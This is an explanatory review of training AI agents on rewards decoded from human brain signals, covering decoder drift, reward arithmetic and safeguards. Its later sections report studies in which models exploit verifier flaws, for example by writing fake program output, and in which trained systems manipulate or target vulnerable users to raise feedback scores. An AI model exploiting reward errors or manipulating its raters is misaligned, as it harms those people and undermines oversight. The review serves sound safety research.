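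Other groups have found usable error signals in brain activity recorded by implants that people already use for control. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a classifier detected periods of faulty cursor control, sometimes before the cursor visibly went off course. Using this signal during live control raised the success rate and made the task feel easier. The benefit was largest where control had been poorest, which is consistent with a less accurate interface having more errors to remove. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports detecting a speech implant's mistakes from the user's brain activity with up to 86% accuracy.

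Such signals might eventually help recalibrate the main decoder. *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* describes a snake game that people steer by imagining hand movements. The researchers made the snake turn the wrong way in 5% of trials to produce ErrPs, which they intend to use as feedback for an interface that adapts to its user. The error decoder would also need to stay calibrated, but researchers could check it against the deliberate wrong turns, which are known errors.

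### Which experiments tested drift

The table compares the main experiments with brain signals. A dash means that the sources named here give no number.

| Experiment | Signal | Live or replayed | Sessions per person | Decoder | Test of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, July 2025 | EEG | Replayed | – | Fixed, trained on other people | None |
| Kim, Shin and Jang, November 2025 | EEG | Replayed | – | Fixed, trained on other people | None |
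| Santaniello, Brower and colleagues | fNIRS | Replayed | 1 | Fixed, trained on the group | Random decoder mistakes only |
| Zhang and colleagues | EEG | Live | 1 for fitting | Fixed | None |
| Weger and colleagues, as described by BCI, Decoded | Implanted electrodes | Live for 2 people | – | Fitted to each person | None described |

None of these experiments followed a learning agent and a live observer from one day to the next. The closest evidence comes from an experiment without a learning agent, *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*. Sixteen people moved a cursor to targets in three sessions, while the software occasionally rotated the cursor's path by varying angles. Decoders fitted to each person detected the resulting ErrPs live and transferred well between sessions. This agrees with the earlier findings that ErrPs are more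 stable across days than many other signals, which is a good reason to choose them for a first long experiment with an agent.

However, the decoder's output was not proportional to the size of the rotation. A system that used the output directly as a penalty could therefore punish large errors too little compared with small ones, even without drift.

Live feedback may also change the person. *Brain-computer interface training fosters perceptual skills to detect errors* describes a method that uses decoded ErrPs to train people to notice small errors, by targeting a late part of the response called the error positivity. If people who supervise an AI system become more sensitive in the same way, they will react to flaws they overlooked when engineers fitted the decoder. The agent's reward would then drop even though its behaviour had not changed, and the drop would reflect a real change in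 what the person notices.

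## How drift distorts the reward an AI system learns

A decoder's hit rate and false-alarm rate determine the average reward it gives, so researchers can use simple arithmetic to calculate how changes in these rates affect the reward before training an agent with a live observer over several days.

### The average reward for a behaviour

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0 for each action that the decoder flags as an error and 1 for every other action. Let e be the share of the agent's actions that the observer considers wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The decoder flags a share h of the wrong actions and a share f of the right ones, so the average decoded reward is

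R = 1 − [f + (h − f)e]

The formula also works for systems that use 1 − p as the reward, if h and f stand for the average value of p after wrong and right actions.

For two behaviours, A and B, that the same decoder scores under the same conditions, the difference in reward is

R(B) − R(A) = (h − f)(e(A) − e(B))

If h is greater than f, the behaviour with fewer errors gets the higher average reward, even if the decoder is poor. If h equals f, every behaviour gets the same average reward. If h is less than f, the behaviour with the most errors gets the highest average reward.

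Drift changes h and f. An upward shift in offset raises both, because more readings of every kind exceed the cut-off. A loss of gain lowers h. A mapping change can push h below f, for example when successes surprise an observer more than errors do.

### A better behaviour that loses

Suppose a robot tries two ways of loading a dishwasher. It makes errors in 20% of its moves with behaviour A and in 10% with behaviour B. In the morning, the decoder has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. By late afternoon, the observer is tired and the electrode gel has dried, so the hit rate has fallen to 0.60 and the false-alarm rate has risen to 0.35. These rates are invented, but large changes do occur. The accuracy of Wilson and colleagues' cursor decoders fell by almost half within one to two weeks.

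| Behaviour | Error rate | Reward early | Reward late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| B | 10% | 0.74 | 0.625 |

If the robot tries A in the morning and B in the afternoon, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.625. Training then favours A, which makes twice as many errors as B. Collecting more reactions on the same schedule only makes the two misleading averages more precise. Even a flawless behaviour would score 0.65 in the afternoon, so nothing the robot did then could beat A's morning score.

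When the observer judges both behaviours at the same time of day, B wins by 0.06 early and by 0.025 late. The late difference is harder to detect. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the number of observations of each behaviour has to be

n = 4[R(A)(1 − R(A)) + R(B)(1 − R(B))] / (R(B) − R(A))²

This gives about 456 observations in the morning and 3,036 in the afternoon, or about 6.7 times as many.

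### When training mixes old and new rewards

Agents change as they learn, so an observer normally sees the improved behaviours later, when the decoder has had more time to drift. How much harm this does depends on whether the training method compares rewards from different times.

The algorithm that trained Kim and colleagues' robot arm stores past actions with their rewards in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, as Kim explains in the thesis. With a live observer, rewards from the morning would stay in the buffer and could conflict with rewards from the afternoon. Kim also suggests updating the decoder occasionally as a person's responses change. This could improve new rewards, but the buffer would still hold the old ones unless engineers decoded the stored EEG again. A reward model trained on reactions from many sessions has a similar weakness, since it could learn to give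 low scores to the kinds of output people saw when their decoders were flagging too many errors.

Many language models learn from comparisons between answers judged at about the same time. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group's average. If one annotator reacted to eight answers within a few minutes, a slow change in the false-alarm rate would affect all eight about equally and mostly cancel out. Faster changes would not cancel out in this way. For example, the annotator might habituate to a flaw that all the answers share and react to it less by the eighth, which would favour the last answers.

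### Correcting for known error rates

If engineers know h and f, they can undo the distortion on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a surrogate. If right actions deserve 1 and wrong actions 0, the surrogates are

- h / (h − f) for an action that the decoder did not flag
- −(1 − h) / (h − f) for an action that it flagged

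With the morning rates, these values are 1.33 and −0.33, and A's average becomes 0.80, which is its true share of correct moves. Wang and colleagues tested this method on five Atari games with artificially corrupted rewards. The method raised the average score of a standard learning algorithm by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at a 30% error rate.

The correction fails if h and f have changed since engineers measured them. The morning correction gives 0.71 when applied to B's afternoon rewards, although 90% of B's moves are correct. A's score is still 0.80, so the wrong behaviour now scores about 0.09 higher than the right one, instead of 0.055 higher.

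An up-to-date correction using the afternoon rates would restore the right order, but the surrogates would be 2.4 and −1.6, so individual rewards would fluctuate more. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed, and this bound grows with 1 / (h − f)². This factor is 2.8 in the morning and 16 in the afternoon, which accounts for most of the 6.7-fold difference above.

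Wang and colleagues' algorithm can also estimate the error rates during training by comparing repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation. This works only if the true reward is the same each time. Otherwise the algorithm can't distinguish a change in the true reward from a mistake in observing it. Human reactions don't meet this condition, because a person may like a joke the first time and dislike it the third.

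*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to rewards on a continuous scale, such as 1 − p, and to distortions that change which behaviour scores highest. It divides the scale into intervals and uses a table of the probabilities that a reward from one interval ends up in another. But one fixed table can't describe a decoder whose mistakes change between morning and afternoon.

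### Averaging over many people

Donoso's proposal averages over groups of annotators, which reduces independent variation but not shared drift. Suppose the false-alarm rates of 100 people vary around a common mean with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard deviation of their average is 0.10/√100, or 0.01, which is small compared with B's morning advantage of 0.06. But if everyone's false-alarm rate rises by 0.15 late in the day, the average also rises by 0.15, regardless of the number of people.

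Most real cases lie between these two. If n people's errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 annotators are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of annotators is worth more than ten. AI judges have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, report that nine leading AI judges carried about two effective votes, because their errors were correlated.

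Time of day is one possible cause of shared drift. *Time of day is associated with paradoxical reductions in global signal fluctuation* analysed fMRI scans of about 900 people at rest, taken between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. on two days. Fluctuations in the whole-brain signal became smaller as the day went on. The researchers had expected the fluctuations to increase in mid-afternoon, because they usually grow when people are less alert.

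It isn't clear how much of this change was in the neurons. *Time-of-Day Effects in Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* used scans from the same project and found that connections within three large brain networks stayed stable through the day, while the parameters describing the blood response changed. A change in either the neurons or the blood response could make a decoder fitted to morning scans less accurate. Neither analysis measured reactions to events, so neither shows how much a decoded reward would shift.

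Even unrelated changes in people's signals can make all their decoders less accurate. If one annotator's cap slips forward and another's slips back, their signals change in opposite ways, but both decoders probably become less accurate because each was fitted to the original cap position. Averaging can smooth out the differences between the decoders, but it can't restore the accuracy both have lost.

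### Whose reactions count more

Averaging decoded rewards gives more weight to people whose decoders have a larger h − f. If a change in the agent's behaviour reduces the share of actions a person objects to by d, that person's decoded reward rises by (h − f)d, where h and f are the rates for that person's decoder.

Suppose Mei's decoder has the morning rates from the dishwasher example and Tom's has the afternoon rates. One change to the agent would lower Mei's share of objections by 10 percentage points and raise her decoded reward by 0.06. Another would lower Tom's by 20 points and raise his by only 0.05. The agent would learn the change that suits Mei, although the other would prevent twice as many objections. Influence over the result can also shift during the day, away from people who tire sooner.

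The problem is harder when the reward depends on the size of a response. Chavarriaga and colleagues note that the brain's response to a person's own errors varies with how much the error matters in the task, and that the response to bad outcomes varies with the person's sensitivity to reward. Response size also varies with factors unrelated to the person's opinion, such as skull thickness. Using the raw size therefore gives more weight to people who care more and to people whose signals are easier to record.

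Engineers could divide each person's responses by that person's strongest response of the day. This removes differences caused by the skull, but also any real difference in how much people care. If a chatbot's joke about cancer devastates Mei and mildly irritates Tom, and neither reacts more strongly to anything else that day, both responses become 1.

Giving everyone equal weight may be fair, like giving everyone one vote. But engineers who do this are deciding how much each person's feelings count, even if their software treats it as a step in cleaning the signal. They can't use the recordings alone to decide what weights are right, because they can't tell how much of a response's strength comes from the person's feelings.

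### Three explanations for a weaker signal

Suppose a decoder flags 32% of an agent's actions in the first week and 26% in the fourth. Any one of the three changes in the table could have caused the drop.

| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Actions the person considers wrong | Actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% | 32% |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10% | 26% |
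| The person stops minding half of the errors | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10% | 26% |
| The decoder misses more errors | 0.50 | 0.20 | 20% | 26% |

In the first case, training is working. In the second, engineers have to decide whether the person's old or new standard should count. In the third, the decoder needs recalibration. The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. The share of flagged actions depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of actions that the person considers wrong.
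2. The last of these can fall because the agent has improved or because the person's judgement has changed.
3. Different changes in these quantities can produce the same share of flagged actions.
4. The learning system receives only the decoder's output.

It follows that the output alone can't always show whether the agent, the person or the decoder has changed.

Epidemiologists know the arithmetic behind premises 1 and 3 from imperfect medical tests. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the share of positive tests is a single number that depends on three unknowns: how common the disease is, how often the test detects it and how often it wrongly reports it. If both error rates are known, the true share follows from

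e = (share flagged − f) / (h − f)

A wrong assumption occasionally produces an impossible result. If the decoder flagged only 15% of actions, the first-week rates would imply that −8% were wrong, so at least one rate must have changed. But if it flagged 26%, the same rates would imply a plausible 10%, which gives no reason to suspect a change.

There is good evidence for premise 2. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone saw the same third walk, in which the dog avoided the forbidden squares but took a detour. People rated the first step of that walk +9.8 on average if the dog had crossed the squares on its first two walks, and −18.3 if it had taken the same detour before.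 They were judging the dog against what it had done earlier. The experiment used no decoder, so decoder drift can't explain the difference.

MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers tend to give less feedback as training continues. This could mean that the learner has improved and needs less correction, or that the trainer is tired.

People's standards can also change over longer periods. Health researchers use the term response shift for a change in what a person's ratings mean, for example when a patient on chemotherapy gets used to exhaustion and begins to call it mild. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 found some response shift. It appeared in only 16.3% of the 4,868 effects tested, and changes in people's internal standards were usually small, with median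 sizes mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies, links such changes partly to people comparing their current health with their earlier health.

Premise 4 is easier to challenge because a decoder's output can contain more information than the share of actions it flags. In the earlier example, where correct moves gave readings of 2 and errors gave readings of 8, an improved agent would make the high readings rarer. A weaker response would lower the high readings without making them rarer. With enough data, engineers could sometimes tell the two apart.

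But readings from single events are noisy, so the two groups overlap. An improved agent may also make milder errors, which could produce weaker responses even when the observer is alert and the decoder is accurate. If the person has stopped minding some errors, the readings look the same as if the agent had stopped making them.

A second kind of measurement would help in some cases. Lewis and Torgerson explain that using two tests in two populations with different rates of disease can reveal all the unknown error rates if the tests' errors are independent. Engineers might use an EEG decoder and a camera that records the observer's face to evaluate two agents of different quality. But fatigue may weaken both the EEG response and facial expressions, so the errors would probably not be independent. Even perfect measurements of the person's reactions would not show whether the agent had improved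 or the person had become more lenient.

More data of the same kind can't always solve the problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for training in which an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. They compare a case where all accepted answers are correct with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the training records have the same statistical distribution, and no program that sees only the record can tell the cases apart. Their checker stays fixed. If it could also drift, the same record would have even more possible explanations.

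### When noise does little harm

Even if this argument is right, training could still succeed, because learning systems often tolerate many wrong rewards, as Kim's robot arm did. Most other evidence of this tolerance comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks a language model's answers.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how random verifier errors affect GRPO. The direction of learning depends on a quantity equivalent to h − f. In their analysis, if this quantity is positive, the model eventually becomes as accurate as one trained with perfect rewards, though it takes about twice as long at a value of 0.5. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments with programming tasks showed the same turning point. They note that the error rates may drift during training, in which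 case the current value gives only the current direction of learning.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much noise a model tolerates. They reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within one percentage point of training without noise, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The true losses could be somewhat larger, because each setting had only a few runs. Errors that affected a whole group also seemed to do less harm than errors in single answers, which is encouraging for slow drift. But Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, whereas a drifted decoder may repeat the same mistake for hours.

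These results support using imperfect decoders as long as the hit rate stays above the false-alarm rate and the agent compares behaviours that people judged under similar conditions. In the dishwasher example, h − f was positive all day, yet the worse behaviour won because the robot compared a morning score with an afternoon one.

The agent must also be unable to exploit the decoder's mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", one model mostly kept doing the arithmetic but stopped improving too early. When it was "python", the model learned to write fake program output with arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict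 this collapse. Similarly, if a person's response to a flaw has habituated, a decoder could miss the flaw and the agent could learn to repeat it.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains why training is especially vulnerable to a verifier's errors. These errors tend to average out when the verifier ranks behaviours that were produced without access to its scores. An agent in training searches for high scores, so it can find a rare case in which the score is wrong and keep producing it.

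The effect of errors also depends on the time available for training and the weight given to the decoded reward. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget. Too high a weight can do harm, as in the November 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. Some models tolerate errors better than others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model still learned well with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so noise may harm other models more than the evidence suggests.

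The decoder's accuracy may also fall because the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. A person watching a capable agent may likewise overlook its subtler errors and show no reaction. If engineers still count these as errors when they score the decoder, its hit rate falls even though the person's brain and the sensors work as before.

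Progress during training doesn't prove that the reward is still informative. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a math test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and one possibility is that the model had already seen the test questions. An agent could therefore keep improving for a while after its decoder had stopped working.

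## Safeguards against drift and manipulation

An agent's progress can't show whether its decoder still works, so engineers need other ways to keep a faulty reward from misdirecting training. Some safeguards limit the harm from unnoticed drift, and others try to detect drift. Most take up the annotator's time.

### Comparing behaviours side by side

The simplest protection is to reorder what people see so that the behaviours being compared appear within a few minutes of each other. Slow drift then affects both scores about equally. In the dishwasher example, the worse behaviour scored higher because the robot tried it in the morning and the better one in the afternoon. Comparing scores only within one person also prevents differences between people's decoders from affecting the result.

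Simply alternating two behaviours, A and B, leaves a small bias. If drift lowers scores by 0.01 per trial, the order ABAB makes B score 0.01 too low relative to A, because B's trials come one step later on average. In the order ABBA, both behaviours have an average position of 2.5, so the drift cancels. Habituation is less regular than this steady drift, so a random order is safer in a long session.

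Interleaving requires the robot to keep performing the old behaviour for comparison, which takes up half of the observer's time. It can't restore lost information, and it picks the wrong behaviour if the false-alarm rate rises above the hit rate. Engineers therefore need to measure both rates too.

### Anchor trials

An anchor trial is an event with a known right answer, inserted to check whether the decoder still works. A robot might drop a spoon on purpose, or a chatbot might claim that Paris is in Italy. The share of these errors that the decoder flags is an estimate of its hit rate h. The number of known errors needed for a given standard error is

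n = h (1 − h) / (standard error)²

Estimating a hit rate near 0.80 with a standard error of 0.05 requires 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² = 64 errors. Errors also have to stay fairly rare, or they stop surprising people. The table assumes one error in every five trials and five seconds per trial.

| Standard error | Known errors | Trials in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 | 80 | 7 minutes |
| 0.05 | 64 | 320 | 27 minutes |
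| 0.025 | 256 | 1,280 | 107 minutes |

Some of the other trials can be the agent's ordinary work, so not all of this time is lost. But an annotator who needs 30 seconds to read each answer would spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on 320 answers. Comparing two batches of 64 errors would probably reveal a fall in the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.60, because that difference is about 2.5 times its standard error. The comparison would usually not reveal a fall to 0.75.

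Engineers could spread the 64 errors over a day, but this works only for slow drift. Wilson and colleagues note that the baseline activity of neurons near an implant can change within minutes, while the movements those neurons respond to often change over days. If a decoder's hit rate is 0.80 in the morning and 0.60 in the afternoon, the day's anchors average 0.70, which is too low for the morning and too high for the afternoon.

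Anchors also have to resemble the errors that matter. A decoder that detects the reaction to a dropped spoon may still miss the reaction to a flaw in an argument, which takes longer to notice. People get used to anchors, so a weak response to the tenth dropped spoon may be a poor guide to how they react to anything else. Varying the errors helps, but someone has to invent them. Matters of taste have no anchors, because nobody knows in advance whether a particular person will like a joke.

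### Asking for a rating now and then

For taste, engineers can ask the annotator to rate a random sample of outputs, perhaps one in 20. The ratings show whether the decoder's output still matches the person's judgment, and they provide labels for refitting it. *EDAPT* (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tested refitting on nine datasets. A decoder that was first trained on many people and then continually fine-tuned with the current user's labels was consistently more accurate than a fixed decoder. Each update took less than 200 milliseconds on ordinary hardware, so the main difficulty is getting the labels.

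Explicit ratings can also drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

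Suppose each person has a stable preference, each judgement matches it with probability q, and errors on the two occasions are independent. The two judgements agree when both match the preference or neither does, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 68% corresponds to a q of 0.80. This figure is rough because it comes from only ten people, and it ignores the option of calling two answers about the same. It is close to the 80% accuracy that researchers often report for decoding single error-related potentials (ErrPs). But the decoders usually had an easier task, because most ErrP experiments use obvious mistakes, whereas these people were choosing between two competent answers.

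Inconsistent ratings also make decoders hard to check. If q is 0.80, even a decoder that always read the stable preference correctly would agree with only 80% of the ratings, and one that read it correctly 80% of the time would agree with 68%.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found larger contradictions in two public datasets of ratings. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When people rated the harmfulness of two requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Averaging wouldn't remove all of this inconsistency, because the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

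The objection is therefore partly right, because ratings are imperfect labels and a decoder fitted to them inherits their faults. But researchers can measure a rater's inconsistency without a decoder by repeating a few questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. A repeated question works like an anchor for taste, with the person's earlier answer in place of a known right one. Questions about strong preferences work better for this, since people repeat those answers more reliably.

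### Alarms that suspend training

A drift alarm monitors the signals or the decoder's mistakes and stops training when they change too much. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* describes a measure that compares neural activity over time without needing labels for what the person intended. It was tested on two people with paralysis who used fixed decoders to control a cursor, one over 142 days and the other over 28. The measure tracked changes in their cursor performance with correlations of 0.93 and 0.72.

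An alarm triggered by changes in brain or body signals works better for a decoder that controls a cursor than for one that reads a person's reactions to an agent. When the agent improves, the observer produces fewer error responses, so the signals change even though the decoder still works. Engineers could avoid this false alarm by monitoring only the moments before each event, but they would then miss a weakening of the error response. An alarm based on signals alone also can't detect every change in the relationship between the signals and what they represent.

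When labels are available, an alarm can check whether the decoder's probabilities still match the outcomes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a method that does this for prediction models in general. Its alarm also goes off when a model gets better, so someone has to inspect the data before deciding what to do.

Frequent checks cause false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every minute for eight hours, would stop training about 24 times in that time even if nothing had drifted. Statisticians have designed tests for continuous monitoring that avoid this problem. In *What Changed?* (2026), one such test produced no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect real changes.

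If the decoder keeps adapting, it may prevent the alarm from detecting drift. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier made of many decision trees that update themselves and are replaced when they become outdated. A separate alarm added up the classifier's errors. After a sudden change in the data, the classifier often recovered before the total reached the alarm's threshold. At one setting, the alarm detected none of 100 changes, compared with 49 when tree replacement was turned off. This was a simulation in which the true label arrived after every prediction, which doesn't happen with decoded reactions.

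Keeping a frozen copy of the decoder and monitoring the copy's errors would avoid the problem. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) similarly recommends reporting the accuracy of frozen and adapted decoders separately, because good results after adaptation can hide an unstable signal.

Suspending training slows the work and can also change whose reactions the agent learns from. If the alarm goes off most often for people with weak signals, the agent learns mainly from people with stronger signals.

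### Trusting the reward less

Engineers can give uncertain readings less weight. Kim, Shin and Jang's formula for the robot arm already ignores undecided decoder outputs. This weighting relies on the decoder's confidence falling along with its accuracy, but drift can make the decoder less accurate without making it less confident. After a large upward offset shift, for example, the decoder classifies every move as an error with high confidence.

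*When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?* (Musienko, 2026) measured this effect with recordings of nine people imagining movements. Artificially mixing the EEG channels, as gel bridging the electrodes might, reduced a fixed decoder's accuracy to 52.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The decoder's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points. A safer weight would depend on the decoder's performance on recent anchors, for example by shrinking the whole reward as the measured gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate narrows.

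Engineers can also limit how hard the agent pursues the reward by penalizing it for differing from a reference model, as in Donoso's formula, by stopping training early, or by giving the brain signal a small weight. Suppose a decoder mistake gives one in 100 possible answers the highest score. A system that picks the best-scoring of four random answers will choose such an answer about 4% of the time, and one that picks the best-scoring of 100 will do so about 63% of the time. Limiting optimization also gives up some of the real improvement, and engineers have to choose the limit without knowing how common such mistakes are.

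### A frozen decoder or an adapting one

A frozen decoder gives the agent a fixed target but becomes less accurate as the person's signals drift. An adapting decoder can follow those signals, but the same behaviour may earn a different reward after each update. The person may be changing too. Researchers call this the two-learner problem in interfaces that people control, and training an AI system on the decoder's output adds a third learner. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) notes that some stability in the decoder helps users learn. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, warns that user and decoder can end up "chasing" each other.

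Musienko, who works for a brain-interface company, argues for adapting only when necessary. With the mixed channels, refitting only the decoder's final step on about 40 labelled trials raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.0%. Refitting the whole network took about 23 times as long and gave an accuracy of 51.2%. Across three datasets and five types of network, refitting the final step added 4.7 percentage points on average. But it brought no reliable gain on two sets of recordings with only natural changes between sessions.

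This seems to conflict with the consistent gains that Haxel and colleagues report, but the decoders' starting points may explain the difference. Haxel's decoder had been trained on other people's data, so some of the improvement probably came from adapting to the user. Musienko's had already been fitted to the same person in an earlier session.

Musienko also tested a rule under which the system refits only if the signals have moved further from the calibration data than they do in about 90% of ordinary sessions. On sessions with natural drift, this lowered the refit rate from 56% to 11%. The rule saves labels, but it relies on the size of the shift, and a small shift can matter a lot if it lies in the direction that separates approval from disapproval.

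Adapting without labels is riskier than adapting with them. Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) warn in *ALIGN* that self-training errors can build up in a speech decoder after a large shift. In AI training, the agent's answers also determine what the annotator sees, and so what data the decoder adapts to. With baseline correction, the annotator's reaction to a steady stream of poor answers will gradually become the baseline. An agent could benefit from this without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

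A reasonable compromise is to freeze the decoder during each block of training and update it between blocks, using labels from ratings or anchors that the agent didn't choose. Engineers who keep the raw recordings can also recompute stored rewards after each update. The decoder still becomes somewhat outdated within each block, and keeping the recordings creates a large archive of people's brain data.

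### Tampering with a decoder

Someone might also interfere with a decoder on purpose. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for brain-computer interfaces, describes risks to the training data, to the signals during use and to the systems that deliver updates. A tampered-with decoder may still pass ordinary accuracy tests.

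Drift makes deliberate interference harder to notice because engineers may mistake a gradual change for ordinary variation. Bagley and colleagues say that existing drift detectors can't distinguish interference from natural drift. Frequent recalibration corrects natural drift but gives outsiders more opportunities to influence the decoder.

The recommended defences are mostly familiar: recording where training data came from, checking that nobody has altered it, restricting access and verifying each update. Some methods also make the decoder harder to mislead. According to *SAFE* (2026), training on deliberately disturbed examples after aligning the EEG can improve accuracy on both normal and manipulated signals. None of these measures helps if someone, or the agent itself, has changed the person who produces the signals, because the signals are still authentic.

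### Changing the person instead of the behaviour

An agent whose reward depends on an observer's bodily state can increase its reward by changing that state. In the earlier example of a weakening signal, a lower hit rate reduced the number of flags as much as halving the agent's errors did. If boredom weakens the observer's responses, the agent can therefore gain as much reward by boring the observer as by halving its errors.

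Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this kind of incentive mathematically. They let the person's state, θ, change over time. It includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can affect it. A system trained on reactions in the moment maximises

R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + … + R(a_H; θ_H)

where R(aₜ; θₜ) is how the person, in their state at step t, evaluates the action at that step, and H is the number of steps the system plans for. Carroll and colleagues place TAMER, an older method in which people score an agent's actions as it works, in this category. Rewards decoded from reactions belong there too.

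In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first step scores −100. But that step also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so showing him more scores 100 each time. Changing Bob therefore gives the higher total score in any plan of three or more steps. They prove a general version for a person with two possible states and a change that can't be reversed. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

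Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait gains clicks immediately and loses trust later, so one-step planning doesn't account for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with each. Judging outcomes by the person's original preferences can keep those preferences from changing, while using only their final preferences rewards manipulation. One cautious objective accepts a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system, which may leave doing nothing as the only option. Regularly asking the person again doesn't necessarily help, because the changed Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

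In simulations, AI systems have learned to manipulate users. The recommender in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) learned to work out a simulated user's politics, polarise the user and then recommend content to suit the user's new taste. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on simulated thumbs-up ratings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with the others. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, so keeping optimization light may not be enough to prevent it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped somewhat but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

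Some small systems already use bodily signals as rewards. The game-playing robot in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) has a reward that includes the player's facial expression and number of skin-conductance peaks. The robot could change both with a well-timed surprise, without making the game better. *PulseRide* (2025) describes a wheelchair that uses reinforcement learning to control how hard its rider works, with training that took less than 20 minutes. The wheelchair is meant to change the rider's effort, and the rider knows this. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) considers a hidden version, in which smart glasses read someone's reactions and continually adjust their persuasion in response.

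Engineers can remove some of the agent's means of influence. They can set a fixed pace of work and fixed breaks, and ask people who weren't present to judge a sample of the outputs. They can also ask the original annotator to judge again the next day, when a passing mood has gone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes explicit limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs. To enforce such a limit, engineers would have to know how the person would have changed without the system, which requires a comparison group and long observation.

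### Ratings, reactions and the state of the rater

Explicit ratings can also be influenced. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to do so. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. The data don't show whether this potential caused the higher ratings.

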